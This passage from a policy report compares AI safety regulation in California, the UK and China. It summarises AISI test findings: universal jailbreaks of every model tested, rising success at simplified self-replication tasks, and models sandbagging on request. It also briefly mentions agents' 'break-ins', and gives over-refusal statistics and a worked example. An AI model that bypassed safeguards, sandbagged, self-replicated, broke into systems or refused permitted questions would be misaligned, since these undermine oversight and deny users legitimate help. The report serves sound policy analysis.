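Companies also change their frameworks, and readers can easily miss the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared each change with the company's account of the revision. If a framework promises tests for risks "including biological and chemical weapons" and the next version mentions only biological ones, Zhu counts the change as material, and as silent if the company's announcement does not mention it.

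On a strict count, 64% of material changes were silent. The figure falls to 30% if a company gets credit for mentioning the general subject without saying what changed. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Of these, 70% were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment.

These numbers are tentative because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person independently checked the results. The study also covers versions from before SB 53, so it does not measure compliance with the law. It still shows a gap in SB 53, which requires a company to justify a material change but not to list what it changed. A company could explain that it was "streamlining" its framework and leave readers to find any promises it had deleted. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of revisions to its main safety policy, so a duty to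 list changes would be practical. Changes to its separate compliance framework are harder to check because Anthropic describes them but has withdrawn the earlier versions.

In February 2026, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* reported an allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group, said that OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous. Whether or not the allegation is true, companies with vague frameworks can more easily use this defence, which would make a lawsuit by the attorney general harder to win.

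### Objections to the state laws

Critics of state regulation worry about a patchwork of conflicting rules. New York reduced the conflict by adopting California's definitions, and a developer can largely satisfy both states with one framework. Both states also let their agencies accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report, finds that the state bills that passed mostly mirror what companies already do and could be a model for a national law. The patchwork objection is therefore weaker here than for laws on hiring or lending, such as Colorado's, although new rules in New York could diverge from California's again.

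The Trump administration wants to override such laws. Moses reports that the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws is targeting California's, among others. The department could join a company's lawsuit, as it did in Colorado.

The compelled-speech objection is more serious, and the xAI case may settle part of it. Governments often require companies to publish facts, such as the ingredients in food. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sides with California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs the information AB 2013 covers because a few large companies control it. A victory for AB 2013 would not automatically protect SB 53, however, because a list of datasets is factual, while an account of how a company judges catastrophic risk is closer to opinion. SB 53 is more careful than AB 2013 about trade secrets, since it lets companies remove them if they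 explain the redaction.

Others think the laws are too weak to deter a company from rushing out a model. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU could fine the latter up to $1.5 billion, which might be enough to deter it.

One defense of SB 53 is that it is mainly meant to produce evidence, which legislators can then use to write better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that developers should design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while the government verifies their claims. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but SB 53 relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It gives no agency the power to test a model or inspect a company. Developers must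 send in "any assessment" of internal risks, but the law sets no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

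## The UK: existing regulators and testing by agreement

Unlike California, the UK has a public body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has tested more than 30, but no British law requires developers to submit models for testing or to publish a safety framework. When AI causes harm in everyday use, the UK relies on its existing regulators, such as those for banking, medicines and data protection.

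### The 2023 white paper

The approach dates from the UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers argued that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation", which Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) picks out as the neatest summary. They proposed no new legislation or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields, mainly through guidance, while a central team in government monitored the results.

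Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* gives the principles' full names. For a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, they might mean the following:

- Safety, security and robustness: the system works reliably, and outsiders can't easily tamper with it.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: applicants know that the bank uses AI and can find out how it reached a decision.
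- Fairness: the system does not discriminate unlawfully.
- Accountability and governance: someone at the bank answers for what the system does.
- Contestability and redress: a rejected applicant can challenge the decision.

Because the principles are non-binding, a bank that ignored the fairness principle would not break any AI rule, though it might well break the Equality Act.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the basic idea. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, explained why in an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said AI has so many applications that regulators should deal with the vast majority of systems at the point of use. A financial regulator knows much more about lending than a general AI regulator would. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that broadly favours AI, agrees in *Getting the UK's Legislative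 Strategy for AI Right* that the approach is adaptable and based on context, but adds that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to carry it out.

At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities involving AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators warned a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that new legal powers would not be enough without more funding and closer cooperation.

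### One faulty model, several regulators

Suppose an American developer releases a language model that treats clumsy English as a sign that the writer is unreliable. Testers could easily miss such a fault. Three British organisations then use the model in their work, and each one disadvantages people who learned English as adults.

| Who uses the model | What goes wrong | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- |
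| A clinic, to sort patients' messages by urgency | Some patients wait too long for treatment | The medicines and medical devices regulator, if the tool counts as a medical device |
| A bank, to assess loan applications | Reliable borrowers are turned away | The Financial Conduct Authority |
| An employer, to rank job applicants | Good candidates get no interview | The Equality and Human Rights Commission, or an employment tribunal |

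The data protection regulator could look at all three, because each involves personal data. Any of these bodies might make the organisation it regulates stop using the model or compensate someone. But the clinic, the bank and the employer can't retrain the model, and none of the regulators is responsible for noticing that three complaints in three sectors have the same cause. The data protection regulator could pursue the developer if it had mishandled personal data in training, but the fault could have arisen without that.

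Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the same gap in practice. It reported in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that UK laws that could apply to AI mostly do so at deployment, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee adds that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. In the example, the developer could do this through its terms of service, and the clinic would then carry the legal risk for a fault it had no practical way to find.

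### How AISI works

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and described its role in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute tests advanced models, does safety research, and passes information between developers, governments and the public. It "is not a regulator", does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

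The founding paper gives two reasons for such a body. Companies carried out most tests of advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. A company can check whether its model answers questions about chemistry, but it may not know which answers would help a weapons programme most.

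The paper set out four areas for early tests:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as cybercrime or acquiring weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told MPs that its work did not centre on free speech or deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He presented this as no change from the team's earlier work, which is hard to reconcile with the second area on the list. AISI still studies some effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but it has moved further from content risk towards capability risk.

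AISI's access to models depends on agreements with developers. It evaluates models before and after release, according to an October 2025 ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that AISI was getting access to recent core models before deployment from developers including Google DeepMind.

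In return, developers get a list of weaknesses and decide whether and how to fix them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

The public learns much less. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

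### What AISI has found

That first public overview, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025. It combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems, with models released up to October 2025. Some of the tests are sets of questions or hacking puzzles that a computer marks. Others require a model to write a full laboratory procedure or work through a mock computer network. Human experts also try to break the safeguards, and some studies compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. For most of the published results, AISI ran each task ten times per model.

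| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that would take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with experts' scores | 40% lower, 2022 | 60% higher, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

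The biology result is less dramatic than it looks. The questions were hard, and the experts, most of whom had PhDs, scored only 38%, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61%.

One of the studies with human participants is more worrying. AISI asked people without scientific training to write a procedure for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. The uncertainty is considerable, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9, and odds are easily confused with probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the calculation would be:

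odds without the model = 20 / 80 = 0.25

odds with the model = 4.7 × 0.25 = 1.175

probability with the model = 1.175 / 2.175 = 54%

A novice still has to carry out a procedure once it is written, but AISI found in separate internal studies that novices with a model's help could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. Each time, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a way to get answers to many kinds of harmful request. Doing so now takes more effort for some models. Of two models released six months apart, one took 10 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse and the other more than 7 hours. Simple, publicly available attacks still worked on other recent models.

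More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

The self-replication figures need more caution because the tests cover 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider, and the models struggled with the later steps, such as keeping a copy of themselves running. AISI had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously or caught one deliberately underperforming in a test without being told to. However, models could underperform on request, and some methods of detecting this became less accurate on complex tasks.

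AISI did not set out to compare developers, and most of its published figures do not identify the model, so a hospital choosing between two models can't learn from those figures which one is vulnerable to a basic jailbreak. AISI also, sensibly, withholds the details of the most dangerous tests.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos better shows what AISI can tell the public about a single model. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that AISI evaluated the model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. In December 2025, AISI had reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, so a government that relied on that report alone would soon have been out of date.

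### What happens when a developer says no

AISI cannot require developers to give it access to a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Its inability to require access became a practical problem in 2026, partly because of decisions in Washington.

On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), does not identify the models, but the US had placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June. Narayan replied with a long-term plan to secure chips, diversify suppliers and build some technology at home, but these measures would not give AISI access to a particular model before its release.

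The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

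By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI therefore lost and regained its access within weeks, without any decision by the British government.

Even where AISI has access, its tests may not cover the harm that occurs. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that some of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. A separate law, the Online Safety Act, deals with much of this kind of content.

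### The Seoul commitments

The UK has also tried to get promises directly from developers. In May 2024 it and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would test whether a model was near them, and describe what it would do if the model was. If a company could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in their assessments.

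In principle, this fits well with AISI's work, because a framework specifies in advance which test results should stop a release, and AISI can supply results that the company did not produce itself. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline or breaking a promise. Before California's law took effect, reviewers found that the frameworks that followed were mostly vague.

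Kyle said Labour would work to make companies' commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to turn AISI into a regulator. The EU's code and California's SB 53 have since given safety frameworks some legal weight, but the UK has not, although it helped to secure the companies' original promise.

### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In office, the government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would soon consult on proposals and would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim of the statutory footing was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, and it would not necessarily have given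 AISI powers over companies.

The plans then slipped. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark restated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows. A witness told the UK Parliament in October 2025 that the consultation had reportedly moved to the new year, and expected the bill to be very narrow because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative plans, did not include an AI bill.

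Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat in cabinet, the first for an AI minister, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins. Sandle reported that Narayan told Reuters on 3 August that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. He did not say how he would judge that, so it is difficult to tell whether AISI's loss of access the following month met that condition.

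Two proposals of very different scope followed from Parliament in September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

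Six days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel also chairs, called for a broad AI bill. It wants a single regulator with the power to impose penalties, a ban on some uses, prior approval for the riskiest ones, and duties for every company in the supply chain. The bill would closely resemble the EU's AI Act and would close the gap in the example of the clinic, the bank and the employer. The government missed its deadline for replying, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

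Byrne's committee, by now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models. In November its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. The report found that the framework lacks, among other things, a statutory power to get access to models, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, controls on a company's internal use of its models, and a power to halt a deployment.

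The committee also wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. Under the EU's code, each company largely makes that decision itself. Another of the ten gaps the committee lists concerns irreversible releases, and AISI's evidence supports the committee on this point. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies.

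In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the UK government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

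- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement does not specify AISI's share.

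Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter about the risks the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. The first guardrail is therefore the hardest to deliver, because a treaty can require companies to report incidents but can't give them a method of control that researchers don't yet have.

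The UK could write the second and third guardrails into its own law but so far has not. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement first and domestic legislation afterwards. The best argument for this order is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. But the G20 includes both countries and works by consensus, so either could delay the compact or weaken it. Byrne's committee also wants an international convention, but alongside domestic law, and warns that no single approach is sufficient.

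### Should testing be compulsory?

Voluntary testing has been fast. AISI examined Mythos in the same month Anthropic previewed it. The EU's AI Office has a detailed statute, but it struggled to get access to the model before the office's enforcement powers began in August. AISI can also change its tests whenever models change, without waiting for legislation. Legislators have been expecting a British AI bill since 2024.

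Supporters of voluntary testing can also point to AISI's expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted leading specialists despite paying less than the private sector, that non-profits worldwide use its testing tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. This is strong evidence that AISI does good work, but weaker evidence that the work must remain voluntary, because Parliament could give the same staff a legal right to ask for models.

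The argument from trust is harder to answer. Companies work with AISI to attack their own safeguards, then fix the weaknesses they find. A company that fears a fine might provide only what the law requires and have its lawyers review every reply. AISI might also lose informal conversations with developers' researchers, which no statute can compel.

But the events of September show that trust does not guarantee AISI access to models. Developers could withhold them at another government's request, and AISI had no legal means of objecting. AISI's own findings on safeguards are also a reason to set a legal minimum. If a model's resistance to misuse depends mainly on how hard its developer tries, a voluntary system will protect the public least from the developers who try least, and those developers also have the least reason to let AISI test their models.

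Accountability is also a problem. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs were away. AISI has reason to be discreet because it depends on companies' trust, but Parliament can't judge whether voluntary testing works if it can't question AISI.

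Even if the UK had been able to compel access, an American company given conflicting instructions by the British and US governments would probably have obeyed the US government and, if necessary, delayed its British launch. The power would be more useful against a company that wanted to sell to British customers but refused access for its own reasons. Compulsory incident reporting is easier to justify because it does not require access before release or delay launches. Developers must already report incidents in the EU, so a similar British rule would add little work.

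The power to stop a release is the hardest to design. AISI's founders warned that tests may not reveal the limits of what a model can do or prove that its safeguards work. If officials could block a model, companies and the public would tend to treat a decision not to block it as approval. AISI would then become partly responsible for release decisions, a role its founders took care to avoid in its founding paper. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the power to a minister or a separate regulator and leaving AISI to supply the evidence.

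## China: tests of content before a service may launch

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied with its answers, a power no British body has. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must test the chatbot's answers, send the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and let officials try the product. Nearly all of the tests are about content risks, and the first risk on the official list is incitement to subvert state power.

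The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023. These interim measures were still in force in late 2026.

### Which services the Interim Measures cover

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. A hospital, for example, can run an unapproved model for its own doctors. The boundary is less clear in practice, because officials seem to treat some products meant only for business customers as public ones.

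Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a set of twelve official values that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It forbids them to generate content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also forbids "fake and harmful information". Providers must prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

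Article 9 makes the provider responsible for a chatbot's answers as their producer. The owner of an online forum can argue that a user wrote an offending post, but a chatbot's provider cannot easily use that defence, even if the user asked for the answer. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

### What the regulators softened

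The CAC had published a much stricter draft in April 2023. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) is a translation of it.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
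| Truth of the output | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to make it more accurate |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it | "Effective measures" to improve it |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Provider must require real names | No such rule in the Measures |
| Fines where other laws set none | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

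MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* counts these rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. Chinese AI experts had objected to having to guarantee the accuracy of training data, an enormous task for a language model trained on billions of items. Commercial rivalry also mattered. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) reports that China loosened the rules as it acknowledged the need to compete for leadership in AI.

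The regulators kept the political prohibitions almost unchanged. They mainly dropped requirements that companies could not meet, such as that a model never make a false statement, and control over work that the public never sees. However, they also dropped a ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", which could have covered a pessimistic forecast about house prices.

### What happens to a model released for download

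The Measures regulate the service, not the model. They do not mention developers who publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. On the most natural reading, running a model for the public counts as a service that generates content for the public, but only publishing the parameters does not.

According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* by AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with this procedure, a company has to complete a full filing for a model it deploys independently, as well as for one it develops or fine-tunes. A start-up in Chengdu that launches a homework helper using an open model on its own servers therefore has to show that the model gives acceptable answers, even though someone else built it. A firm in Berlin that offers the same model only to German schools has no duties under the Measures.

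German pupils may still notice the effects of the Chinese rules. The official test standards measure the model's raw output, before any filter changes it, so a developer has good reason to train refusals into the model itself. If the developer then publishes the parameters, the published model includes those refusals but not the filters that run on the company's servers.

If a foreign service that reaches users in mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

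### How a filing works

A service must go through a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase sounds narrow but generally covers all public chatbots and image generators. Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, which Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, used to reconstruct it:

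1. The company registers its algorithm, under a procedure that dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. This is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model against the official standard, or hires someone else to do so, and writes a security assessment.
3. It sends the provincial office of the CAC this assessment, the user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
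4. It gives officials test accounts. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The national CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a public list. The company must display the model's name and filing number in its product.

The lawyers disagreed about who tests the models. Some said provincial offices do it themselves, while others said those offices only forward documents to Beijing. Some had also heard that the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing.

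Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only have to register their assessments with the local CAC office. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Sheehan's description fits the interviews better, because a company cannot launch a model that keeps failing. Companies never officially fail, since they can always adjust the model and try again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

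The procedure is simpler for a company that builds a product directly on a model that has already completed a filing. For example, a travel agency that connects its trip planner to such a model through an API only needs to register with the local CAC office. If the agency fine-tunes the model on its own data, it needs a full filing.

The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals up to 31 October 2026. The earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

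| Date | Services filed | Products registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings well outnumbered registrations in 2025, but in the first ten months of 2026 companies registered 520 products and filed 497 services. More companies seem to be building on other companies' models instead of running their own. Foreign companies can complete a filing too. *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, links to a November report that Apple Intelligence had completed one covering tablets and laptops.

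### The official test standards

The Measures do not specify how to test a model. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, first set out the details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003). Its successor is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. This standard, better known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies that have to pass the tests, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft it.

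The newer standard is voluntary, like other GB/T standards, but a company that ignores it will probably struggle to complete a filing. Both documents list the same 31 risks.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health |
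| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, use of someone's likeness |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance |

Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means the first 29 risks, the company must not use the source. After collection, it checks the data again, filters all of it, and samples the result.

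For the model itself, the company writes three sets of questions.

The largest set of questions has at least 2,000 that might provoke a forbidden answer. It includes at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the company decides how to use the rest.

Another set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, again covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The last set has at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

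| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to provocative questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

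The last test stops a company from making its model safe by having it refuse too many questions. It also means that a model can't refuse all questions about politics. If a pupil asks how the National People's Congress works, the model has to answer without harming the national image. The easiest way to do both is to give the government's own account.

The standards also cover subjects that have little to do with politics. Companies need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information, and they may not scrape websites that opt out through robots.txt. Users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, within four clicks if the option is in a menu.

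### What changed in 2025

All the pass marks stayed the same, but several of the rules around them changed:

- The samples of training data now apply separately to text, images, audio and video, so a company that trains on text and images has people check 8,000 items instead of 4,000.
- The question sets must cover every type of output and every language that the service supports.
- The list of risks and the detailed test methods are now "for reference". The 90% pass mark is still in the main text, as is the 5% limit for data sources, but the pass marks for refusals are only in the reference section.
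- Companies no longer have to suspend users who enter forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. They set their own limits and announce them.
- Models that run on a phone need a built-in safety module, with a keyword list that updates when the phone is online.

The 2025 text also omits some rules from the 2024 document. One barred companies from training on information that the state blocks, which arguably included harmless articles on blocked websites. Another required anyone building on a third party's foundation model to choose one with a completed filing. Dropping that requirement may matter less than it seems, because the lighter registration is still available only for products built on models with completed filings. The 2025 text also leaves out a clause about long-term dangers, such as models that could copy themselves or help to make weapons.

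The newer standard is therefore more thorough about some content and more relaxed about some procedures. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### A worked example: one model passes, another refuses too much

Suppose a company has trained two versions of a chatbot and wants to file one of them. Version A is fairly talkative. Version B has had extra training to avoid trouble. The company runs both through the tests, with these invented results:

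| Test | Version A | Version B | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 931 of 1,000 (93.1%) | 988 of 1,000 (98.8%) | At least 90% |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 940 of 1,000 (94.0%) | 991 of 1,000 (99.1%) | At least 90% |
| Refusals when it should refuse | 287 of 300 (95.7%) | 299 of 300 (99.7%) | At least 95% |
| Refusals when it should answer | 11 of 300 (3.7%) | 33 of 300 (11.0%) | At most 5% |

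Version A passes. Version B does better on the first three tests but fails the last one, where the limit is 15 refusals:

5% × 300 = 15

The company reads the 33 refusals and finds that Version B won't explain what a Tibetan festival celebrates or name the provinces that border Xinjiang. Its extra training taught it to avoid mentioning certain regions. The company has to retrain it on harmless questions about those regions and repeat the tests.

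A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so it counts as an acceptable answer. A model that refused every question would score 100% on the first three tests and fail only the last.

Version A passed even though people found forbidden content in 69 of its 1,000 answers. Its users would see such content much less often, because the test questions are meant to provoke it and the company can add filters afterward.

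A model can also pass by luck. One that would refuse 6% of all suitable harmless questions should fail, but it has slightly more than a one in four chance of refusing 15 or fewer in a random sample of 300. A company with such a model would probably pass if it ran the test several times and reported the best result.

The bigger weakness is that the company writes its own questions, so it can meet every quota and still choose questions its model handles well. The officials' tests should catch the worst cases, but the CAC does not publish its questions or results, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests are.

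### Do Chinese models refuse more political questions?

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers.

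Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI products, reported a much higher figure in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 refused 85% of the 1,360 prompts the company wrote on subjects that are sensitive in China. Promptfoo chose the prompts because it expected refusals, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get one.

It is harder to establish why the Chinese models refuse. Developers may have trained them to, or the models may have learned mostly from a heavily censored Chinese internet. Pan and Xu's use of two languages helps separate these explanations. English text about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, for example, is plentiful, so if missing data were the whole explanation, the gap between Chinese and American models should have largely disappeared in English. It did not, which suggests that deliberate training plays a large part.

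That still does not prove that the Interim Measures caused the refusals. Chinese internet companies censored political content long before 2023 and might have done the same with chatbots under the older laws. A better test would compare the same model before and after its filing, or a company's domestic service with its foreign one.

These models could still pass the official test for refusing too much, despite their high refusal rates, because many of the researchers' questions could belong in the set that a model is supposed to refuse.

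### Enforcement and the AlienChat case

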